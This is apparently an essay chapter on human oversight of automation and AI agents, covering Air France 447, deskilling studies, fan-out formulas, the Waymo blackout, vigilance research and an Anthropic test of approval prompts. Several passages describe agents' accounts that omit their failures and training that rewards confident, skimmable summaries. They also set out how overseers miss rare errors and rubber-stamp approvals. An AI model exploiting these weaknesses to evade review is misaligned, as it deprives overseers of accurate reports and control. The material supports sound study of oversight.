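Both co-pilots had ample flying hours. One had flown 4,479 on this type of aircraft and its close relative, more than three times as many as any of the Qantas pilots had on the A380. But neither had trained in flight for unreliable airspeed or for flying manually at high altitude. They had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed a few months earlier, but it had none of the fault messages that now filled the display, and they didn't connect it with what was happening.

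The Air France crew faced unreliable airspeed, a problem for which a procedure already existed. Nobody had planned for the combination of damage on the Qantas A380, but its crew could break the emergency into mostly familiar pieces and deal with them one at a time because the aircraft kept flying while they worked.

The comparison favours Leveson's prediction, although the two flights differed in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate a cause. The other flights the BEA examined support her case more strongly. Crews that lost their speed readings in cruise never used the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, so the two co-pilots reacted much as other pilots had. Because those earlier flights had not strayed far from their flight paths, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the existing procedure a sufficient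 safeguard. Hollnagel could fairly reply that those crews landed safely without using the procedure.

### When experience can be trusted

Both crews relied partly on intuition, judgments that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had spent his studying firefighters and nurses whose intuition was very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists tried to work out when intuition is reliable.

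"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough that cues a person can perceive are reliably related to what happens next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those relations through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and experienced firefighters meet both conditions, while people who pick shares or forecast politics years ahead do not. Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has this skill, because people can feel just as sure where there was nothing to learn.

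People can also be expert at only part of their job. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors who are skilled with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. A refund supervisor could easily be the same, quickly catching a miscalculated sum but taking longer to notice that someone is lying.

People who oversee AI agents often lack regular cues. A supervisor may learn in March that the agents mishandle partial refunds, then find in June that a new model handles those correctly but makes a different mistake. The cues people do pick up can mislead them. Research reviewed by Mitchell and colleagues found that users treated fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and that experienced developers assumed code was correct because it passed its tests. An agent's account of its work can leave out its failures, so reading more of it doesn't necessarily help.

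Supervisors often get poor feedback on the decisions they approve. Nobody complains about an undeserved refund, so the supervisor who approved it hears nothing and becomes a little more confident. Programmers get better feedback because a bad change often breaks something they can see, though a security hole may stay hidden for years. Employers can improve feedback by checking how a sample of approved decisions turned out and telling the people who approved them.

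Even good intuition has limits when the case is really new. Klein's firefighters usually recognise a situation as a familiar kind, think of one course of action and imagine carrying it out before trying it. That works when a strange event has familiar parts. Otherwise an overseer has to reason slowly from an understanding of how the system works, which takes time the Air France pilots didn't have.

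### The tasks nobody could automate

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge looked at factories and power stations where computers had taken over from human operators. Designers often automated because they considered people unreliable, but they still left people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator ended up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, including the hardest one, taking over when the automation failed.

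Automation then removed the practice those jobs required. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge suffers too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Someone who has to step in suddenly also has no time to get a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.

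She saw that the problem would grow. The first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and they relied on skills that their successors would never acquire. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would have the fewest chances to learn on the job.

Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, worried that unmanned aircraft would bring this "control-room problem" to aviation. Ordinary pilots and air traffic controllers are busy most of the time, which keeps them in practice. Someone supervising a highly autonomous aircraft does very little for long periods and then has to act at once. Quiet periods also reduce attention, which is a separate problem from lost skill.

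Air France 447 fits the description quite well. The BEA observed that pilots rarely meet an approaching stall after their initial training, yet the safety case assumed they would still recognise one and respond correctly within seconds. An internal Air France review, conducted after several accidents and incidents, found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills. But we can't tell from the accident how much skill these two pilots had lost, because nobody had measured their earlier skill.

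### Measuring the loss

The best-known recent study, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), measured how well doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI after the centres had introduced it. The AI tool highlights possible growths on the screen, and doctors used it on some dates but not on others. The study compared the examinations done without the tool with examinations from before its introduction.

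In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, working without the tool, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

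The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The patients before and after were different people, and the researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not adjust for everything. The doctors were also busier, with the number of examinations in the study rising from 795 to 1,382. During the second period, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients even with the tool switched on, below the rate before it arrived. If the tool helps at all, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use the tool for several months and others to work without it, then compare both groups working unaided.

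An experiment with pilots suggests that different abilities fade at different rates. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Overseeing AI agents involves almost no manual work, so the abilities the pilots retained best matter least for that job.

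People may also fail to acquire a skill at all. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers who had the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is much of an overseer's work with coding agents. Because of the random assignment, the experiment is stronger evidence of an AI tool's effect than the Polish study is. But it covered a single short session, and the developers who had the assistant might catch up after a year of working with the library.

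### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent get less practice at weighing evidence and doing the task themselves, so they know less about the work they are supposed to check and miss more mistakes. They become least prepared for unusual cases, where the agent's mistakes matter most.

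Developers may train and evaluate AI agents using people's approvals, a step that did not exist in the control rooms Bainbridge described. If a tired overseer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it, the developer's system records a success. Further training then makes such summaries more common, and overseers check them even less. Developers can cause this without wanting careless users, simply by treating approval as proof that someone examined the action.

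The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues suggest it as a possibility without measuring it. Much of their evidence also concerns people who use AI to produce something, not people who supervise it, such as initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. That may reflect how little effort the writers were making at the time, and it doesn't show whether they would be worse at catching an agent's mistakes a month later. Researchers could test the claim more directly by planting known errors in agents' work and following the same overseers for several months.

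Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder, though people do learn hard things when they get good feedback. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs help, but argue that they won't solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and a person who no longer knows the work can't judge them. They also doubt that better-aligned AI will make vigilance unnecessary, because training on people's preferences can't correct errors that the raters fail to notice.

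The proposed remedies for lost skill are fairly simple. Overseers should regularly do the underlying work without AI and sometimes record their own decision before seeing the agent's. Employers should also move people between assisted and unassisted work. At the refund desk, each supervisor might settle ten claims a day from scratch, using part of the time the agents save to stay competent.

### What people add to a capable AI system

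AI agents now handle many requests that nobody programmed them to expect, often better than the person watching. Alexander and colleagues argued that autonomous systems needed people because only people had general intelligence, and that AI research was nowhere near providing it. That argument is no longer a safe basis for human oversight, so an overseer has to add something the agent lacks, which being human doesn't guarantee.

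A supervisor who reviews every decision must rarely overturn correct ones to reduce the total number of errors. Suppose the agents get 20 refunds in every 1,000 wrong. The supervisor catches half of these errors, leaving ten, but also wrongly reverses 2 per cent of the 980 correct decisions, which adds about 20 new errors and brings the total to about 30. To break even, the supervisor must wrongly reverse no more than about 1 per cent of the correct decisions. If the agents improve until they make only two errors in 1,000, that limit drops to about one in 1,000. A supervisor whose own accuracy stays the same can therefore start to add more errors than they remove as the agents improve. This calculation counts all errors equally, however, and a company may be willing to delay 20 small refunds to stop one very large wrong payment.

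In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the people.

More recent medical studies suggest that much depends on how human and AI judgments are combined. In *Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) had five language models diagnose 2,133 written cases for which doctors had already given more than 40,000 sets of possible diagnoses. Pooling the doctors' and models' answers gave more accurate results than pooling either group's alone. The doctors and the models tended to make different mistakes, so when the models missed the right diagnosis, doctors often supplied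 it. But the doctors made their diagnoses without seeing anyone else's, unlike an overseer who reviews an agent's finished recommendation.

When people have to work through a conversation with the AI, the advantage can disappear. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public short medical scenarios. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people using other sources of their choice. The participants often left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the model's replies. Because the study tested lay people with models from 2024, it is weak evidence about trained overseers today. It does show that willing users can fail to benefit from most of a capable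 system's ability when they have to converse with it.

Combining AI with radiologists has worked well in Swedish breast cancer screening. In the AI group of MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system scored each scan for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. This found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every scan without AI. Results published in 2026 showed that no more cancers were diagnosed between screenings in the AI group than in the other group. The trial did not measure what the radiologists added to the AI's performance, because no group had its scans read by AI alone.

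People can still stop serious mistakes by capable agents. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a human reviewer stopped an agent's harmful contribution to a real software project. One case isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers miss harmful contributions.

A refund supervisor can phone the customer, or ask the warehouse why thirty kettles broke in the same week, to learn things missing from the records the agent reads. They can also decide that the shop's policy is wrong, not just how to apply it. The supervisor does not need to be cleverer than the agent to do this, but does need to look into the claim for themselves before accepting the agent's answer.

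## How many AI systems one person can supervise

While a supervisor investigates one agent's claim, the other agents keep running unsupervised. So the number of AI systems one person can supervise depends on how long each system can run without help and how long the help takes. Robotics researchers worked out the arithmetic in the early 2000s for one person directing several robots, and it also applies to driverless cars and software agents.

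### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of automated systems one person can supervise without performance falling. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot goes on working acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person takes to bring it back up to standard. The formula is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

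Suppose a warehouse robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. During the nine minutes the person can help nine other robots, so the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10.

A robot can have a long neglect time without being a good robot. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A robot that accepts orders written in formal logic might run alone for hours, but the orders could take so long to write that the person gains nothing. Neglect time also depends on the supervisor, since people who distrust a robot step in sooner.

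The person spends most of the interaction time thinking. They have to choose which robot to help, work out its situation, plan what it should do, and express the plan as an instruction. Choosing a robot and working out its situation both take longer when there are more robots, so fan-out rises more slowly than the formula suggests. Olsen and Goodrich think regaining context after each switch is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. A supervisor who switches from a refund for a broken kettle to a dead man's frozen account has to read the second case from the beginning before deciding anything.

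The formula also assumes that help arrives the moment a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a system spends waiting. It may wait in a queue because the person is busy with another system, or it may wait because the person hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. The corrected formula is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

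If each warehouse robot waits an average of two minutes before its one minute of help, the fan-out drops from 10 to 4, because 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction for waiting time in a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. The correction cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, and most of the waiting came from problems the operator hadn't noticed. The prediction still fell by 36 per cent in a highly automated version, where the operator dealt only with exceptions but still had to notice when a drone needed help. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. They offer the corrected formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can manage, not as a forecast.

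### When every system needs help at once

Both formulas use average times, which can make an operation look safe when it is highly vulnerable. Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars. Each asks for help once every two hours, and a request takes an operator 30 seconds. That makes 500 requests an hour, or about 4.2 hours of work, so the company needs at least five operators. It puts eight on duty, and each is busy about half the time. If the requests arrive independently, roughly one in fourteen finds all eight operators busy and waits about eight seconds.

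Then the power fails across the city, and each car needs help after every six minutes of driving. The fan-out per operator falls from about 240 cars to 6 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 13, so eight operators can keep at most 104 cars going. Together they answer 16 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets help once every 62.5 minutes. In that time it drives for six minutes and waits nearly an hour for 30 seconds of help. At any moment, about 900 cars are stationary.

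The fleet also gets into this state quickly. If the cars reach their first difficult junctions at random times, about 570 of them will have stopped within six minutes. To keep the whole fleet moving, the company would need at least 77 operators, who would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day.

Chance alone would hardly ever produce such a surge. If requests were independent and averaged 500 an hour, the count would fall between about 455 and 545 in 19 hours out of 20, and the eight operators can handle 960. But the cars in a fleet share the same streets, weather, phone network and software, so a single cause can make them all send requests at once. Operators can learn little about this risk from months of smooth operation. AI agents carry the same risk, because hundreds of them may run on the same model and get stuck on the same problem. A kettle recall, for instance, could send dozens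 of claims to the refund supervisor in one morning.

The operators in this example have enough variety in Ashby's sense, because nearly every car needs the same answer, which is to treat the dark junction as a four-way stop. But they can give that answer to only one car at a time.

Operators at oil refineries and chemical plants faced the same problem decades ago. Their control systems sound an alarm when a measurement leaves its normal range, and one failed pump can push dozens of measurements out of range at once. In July 1994 an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and about five hours later part of it exploded. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Throughout the crisis, the plant was pumping liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut,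 although the control system showed the valve as open.

Engineers call this an alarm flood. Under the American standard on alarm systems, ISA-18.2, a flood starts when ten or more alarms reach one operator within ten minutes. The two operators at Milford Haven had about 125 each in that time. Over longer periods, the standard treats about six alarms an hour as acceptable and about twelve as the most an operator can manage. Because 140 alarms in one half hour would still average fewer than six an hour over a day, the standard also recommends that floods take up less than about 1 per cent of the time. These figures are for alarms that each require the operator to do something. They may be a fair guide to how many approval prompts a person can think about, though a person could click through more.

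### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage became serious at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, was running driverless taxis.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, so they could cross these junctions without help. Sometimes, though, a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced these confirmation requests out of caution when its service was young. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

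For the first few hours they had little trouble. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 pm. Replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and increased its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to fetch the rest. Waymo notes that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so it is not an exact measure of the backlog. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described the event as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure in the filing is for stops, and some cars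 stopped more than once.

At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, according to the SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

The people whose job was to sort out such obstructions were overloaded as well. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The city supervisor who called the hearing contrasted this with the 30 seconds that the law requires. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline.

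### What went wrong

Waymo's own account of the blackout describes a backlog. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that several experts at first suspected a different problem, that the blackout had cut the phone network and with it the cars' link to the remote staff. Before Waymo gave its account, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought the company couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once, and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having problems.

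The filing largely supports this. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend the service after the surge began, while more than half the cars in the imaginary fleet above had stopped within six minutes. Waymo told the hearing that it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. These reasons for waiting are understandable, but suspending a service late achieves less than suspending it early, because cars that are already out still have to get past dark junctions on their way home and may send more requests.

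If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second reply, the replies would have taken about 58 hours in total. About five people could have handled that between noon and 11 pm if the requests had arrived evenly. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at a time. It has not published how many requests arrived in the busiest hour, or how many of the staff on duty could answer them. Its software passes each request only to someone certified for that type, so the number of staff available to answer may have been well below the total.

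Poor handling of the queue may have made the shortage worse. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before Waymo had explained the backlog, suggested that the company might lack a good system for ranking, assigning and reassigning requests, a weakness Smith had seen elsewhere in the industry. Without one, delays can grow well beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and a reply to a blocked car does not free it until the car in front moves, so the order of replies mattered. In the imaginary fleet, a stopped car loses only its own time, but on a real street it can also create more work for the people clearing the queue.

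Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the correction to the fan-out formula and later advised the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Her criticism is fair. Unlike the failures in which nobody had a procedure, this one happened even though Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights and taught its cars how to cross them. Waymo hadn't prepared for the number of cars that would request confirmation on the same evening.

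KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that a Waymo manager admitted at the hearing that the company "did not perform well" in communicating with the city, and promised a line that would always be open during large events. Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can now mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. This addresses the real shortage, which is staff time, because one decision about a region replaces many identical replies. But both changes are for dark traffic lights. An earthquake or a flood would raise different questions, which staff may still need to answer for each car individually.

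### How many people serve how many cars

Outsiders have had trouble finding out how well staffed these services are. In January 2026, Waymo refused to tell the California regulator how many of its cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Waymo published the figure three weeks later.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) gives about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, though they have since relaxed the rule.

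The figure of 43 is not a fan-out in the original sense, because Waymo's staff aren't each assigned a set of cars. Whoever is free answers the next request, usually within seconds. The fleet was providing 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer 8,400 an hour, or three to four per ride, which is probably plenty on an ordinary day.

Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey says the company bases its staffing on expected mileage and on records of requests by city and time of day. The letter adds that requests per mile have fallen as the cars have improved, and that staffing will change accordingly. Staffing this way is sensible for ordinary days but can make a blackout worse. Suppose the 1,000 imaginary cars improve until each needs help only once every four hours, and the company cuts its operators from eight to four. Each operator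 is as busy as before, and the averages look just as good. If the improvement doesn't help in a blackout, each car waits nearly two hours per request instead of one.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies Markey wrote to refused to say how often their remote staff step in. Without that rate, nobody outside the companies can calculate the staff's workload on an ordinary day, let alone during an emergency. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would have more capacity. The published figures are also getting old. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts Waymo's rides in September 2026 at about 357,000 a week in California alone, close to its weekly total across all its cities in February.

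A company can also protect its staff by limiting the demand on them. Zoox, which runs robotaxis, told Markey in a letter that it tracks how busy its remote workers are in real time. When they become overloaded, it can bring in more people, move work to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Only reducing the fleet still works when every centre is full, provided the company does it early. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, told the senator that a lorry whose request goes unanswered will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the motorway. One lorry can do that safely, but the blackout showed that hundreds of vehicles stopping in one city can be a hazard.

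### Supervising several AI agents

Software developers now face the same question with coding agents. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organisation who regularly run several agents at once. Most ran two to four at a time, most commonly three. They had usually tried no more than eight, though one person gave small, separate tasks to as many as 20 agents running in the cloud.

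Most of the developers had started running several agents because they had nothing to do while one worked, as the fan-out formula would predict. One developer who ran five or six described being almost constantly busy answering the agents' questions or redirecting them. In the interviews, developers also described both of the delays that Cummings and Mitchell had added to the formula. They missed that an agent had stalled or was waiting for them, lost track of which window was doing which job, and struggled to resume a task after an interruption.

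Long and colleagues then built a tool to reduce these burdens. It helps the developer divide up the work, keeps a record of what each agent has done, and shows on one screen which agents need attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with the tool and with their usual setup. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63 per cent higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest. They also reported less switching between tasks and less effort keeping track.

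But the developers did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent. The study was small and may have missed a modest improvement, and how in control people feel may not match how much control they have. Still, the result makes sense. The tool made it easier to see which agent needed help and what it had been doing, but the developers had to judge for themselves whether the code was right.

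Making that judgment thoroughly takes a lot of time. Long and colleagues cite an estimate from Anthropic that a task produces about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output. At a normal reading speed of 238 words a minute, reading it all takes over 13 minutes. If the agent needs 20 minutes to produce it, the fan-out is about 2.5. If a developer skims the output in two minutes instead, the same formula gives a fan-out of 11.

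More capable agents don't necessarily raise the fan-out. If an agent works alone for ten times as long but produces ten times as much to read, neglect time and reading time both grow tenfold, and the fan-out stays at 2.5. It rises only if people can check the work faster than they can read it, for example by running tests, or if they decide that some of it doesn't need checking.

The formula can't show whether that decision was a good one. Neglect time ends when performance drops below an acceptable level, so someone has to be able to see the drop. This was easy with the early robots, which stopped when they hit an obstacle. A coding agent that introduces a security hole keeps completing tasks, and a developer who overlooks the hole appears to be supervising it successfully. Fan-out measured by completed tasks will therefore look highest for the people who check least.

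## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

A developer who skims the work of several coding agents may have decided that most of it doesn't need a close look. But people also check less without deciding to, and psychologists have found several causes. Designers of oversight need to know which cause applies, because a rest break may help with one but not another.

### Attention during a long watch

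In the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, describes how the Royal Air Force took the problem to the psychologist Norman Mackworth.

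In experiments published in 1948, Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and report its rare jumps of two steps at once. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. At least half of the decline usually happens in the first 15 minutes.

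Researchers have argued since the 1960s about what declines when people monitor something for a long time. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this work, sets out the main possibilities using signal detection theory. The theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from the background, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before reporting a signal. A count of misses alone can't show which has changed. If the refund supervisor catches fewer bad payments in the afternoon than in the morning because he has become more reluctant to intervene, he will also stop fewer good payments by mistake. If he can no longer tell good payments from bad as well, he may stop as many good ones as before. The review adds that people may stop looking for a while because they are daydreaming or half asleep. They then stop fewer payments of both kinds, which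 is hard to distinguish from a mixture of lower sensitivity and greater reluctance to intervene.

Some remedies work whatever the explanation for the decline. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, feedback on performance, or even a telephone call could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment that the review describes, a 30-second interruption every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

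These results may not fully apply to people who supervise AI agents, because refund claims vary more than a moving pointer does. The evidence on complicated tasks is mixed. When one researcher asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Other researchers had people watch 6 to 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed signals throughout.

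### Steady automation and other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, showed that people can neglect an automatic system for a different reason. In their study, 40 people operated a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

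When people monitored an automated routine alongside other tasks, after about 20 minutes they were much worse at catching its failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether the reliability was constant or changing.

Fading attention can't easily explain this, because it should also have harmed the people whose only task was monitoring. The participants seem to have given their attention to the tasks that visibly needed it. High reliability doesn't fully explain it either. For some participants the routine's reliability was constant but poor, and that consistency itself seems to have encouraged them to stop looking.

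Most people who supervise agents have other work to do at the same time, like the busy participants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

### Errors too rare to look for

People are also more likely to miss something simply because it seldom appears. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search pictures of jumbled objects for a tool. The volunteers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

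*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises the usual explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, and they give up sooner when a search seems to contain nothing. As a result, they also raise fewer false alarms.

*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty answers they can correct if given the chance. A short delay before an approval takes effect, with a button to withdraw it, might therefore let overseers withdraw some bad approvals, though it wouldn't help an overseer who never noticed anything wrong.

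The rarest targets are much harder to find. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that each tenfold drop in how often an illegal item appeared in a baggage-screening game lowered players' detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players spotted these 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time.

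In the game, whether people missed an item depended on how rare that particular item was. This is a problem for human oversight because companies want overseers mainly for unusual cases. A supervisor may become good at catching the agents' common mistakes and still miss a kind that occurs twice a year.

It also means that better agents may not reduce the number of uncaught errors by much. Suppose the refund agents make a particular mistake in 10 of every 1,000 claims, and the supervisor spots 92 per cent of these mistakes, as the players did with the more common items. About 0.8 mistakes per 1,000 claims get through. A new model then makes the mistake only once in 1,000 claims, but the supervisor's detection rate drops to 27 per cent, so about 0.7 get through, almost as many as before. Real supervisors won't match these rates exactly, but a drop in detection still offsets some of the gain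 from fewer mistakes.

Researchers have had trouble getting people to stop missing rare targets in visual searches. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly helped, though it also led to more false alarms. Employers could do something similar by planting test cases among real ones.

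The work would be slow even for a person immune to all these effects. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes 30 seconds to read, a reader who catches every dangerous request needs an average of eight hours and 20 minutes to find each one. If the reader also mistakes 1 per cent of the safe requests for dangerous ones, there are about ten false alarms for each real catch. After enough false alarms, the reader might naturally start to ignore their own suspicions.

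### Accepting the system's answer

Checking offers no protection if the overseer lets the system's answer determine what they see. Automation bias means following an automated system's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. A complacent refund supervisor never opens the photograph of the broken kettle, while one with automation bias opens it but sees the damage as deliberate because the agent's note says it looks that way.

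Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by refusing the honest owner of the kettle. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm. Omissions are hard to distinguish from complacency, since in both cases a person takes the lack of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats the two as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. The review found automation bias in experts and teams as well as in individual beginners, and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent it.

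A company can find out why supervisors approve bad payments by recording what they look at. If they don't open the evidence, they need more time or fewer claims to review. If they open it and still agree with the agent, more time may not help, but having them decide before they see the agent's answer might.

### What Claude Code's users approve

Claude Code used to ask most users to approve actions one at a time. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most of its subscription plans to "auto mode", in which an automated classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of approval prompts, an experiment comparing the classifier with human reviewers.

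A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Given the same commands, the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

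| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so in this study they would have added very little as a second safeguard.

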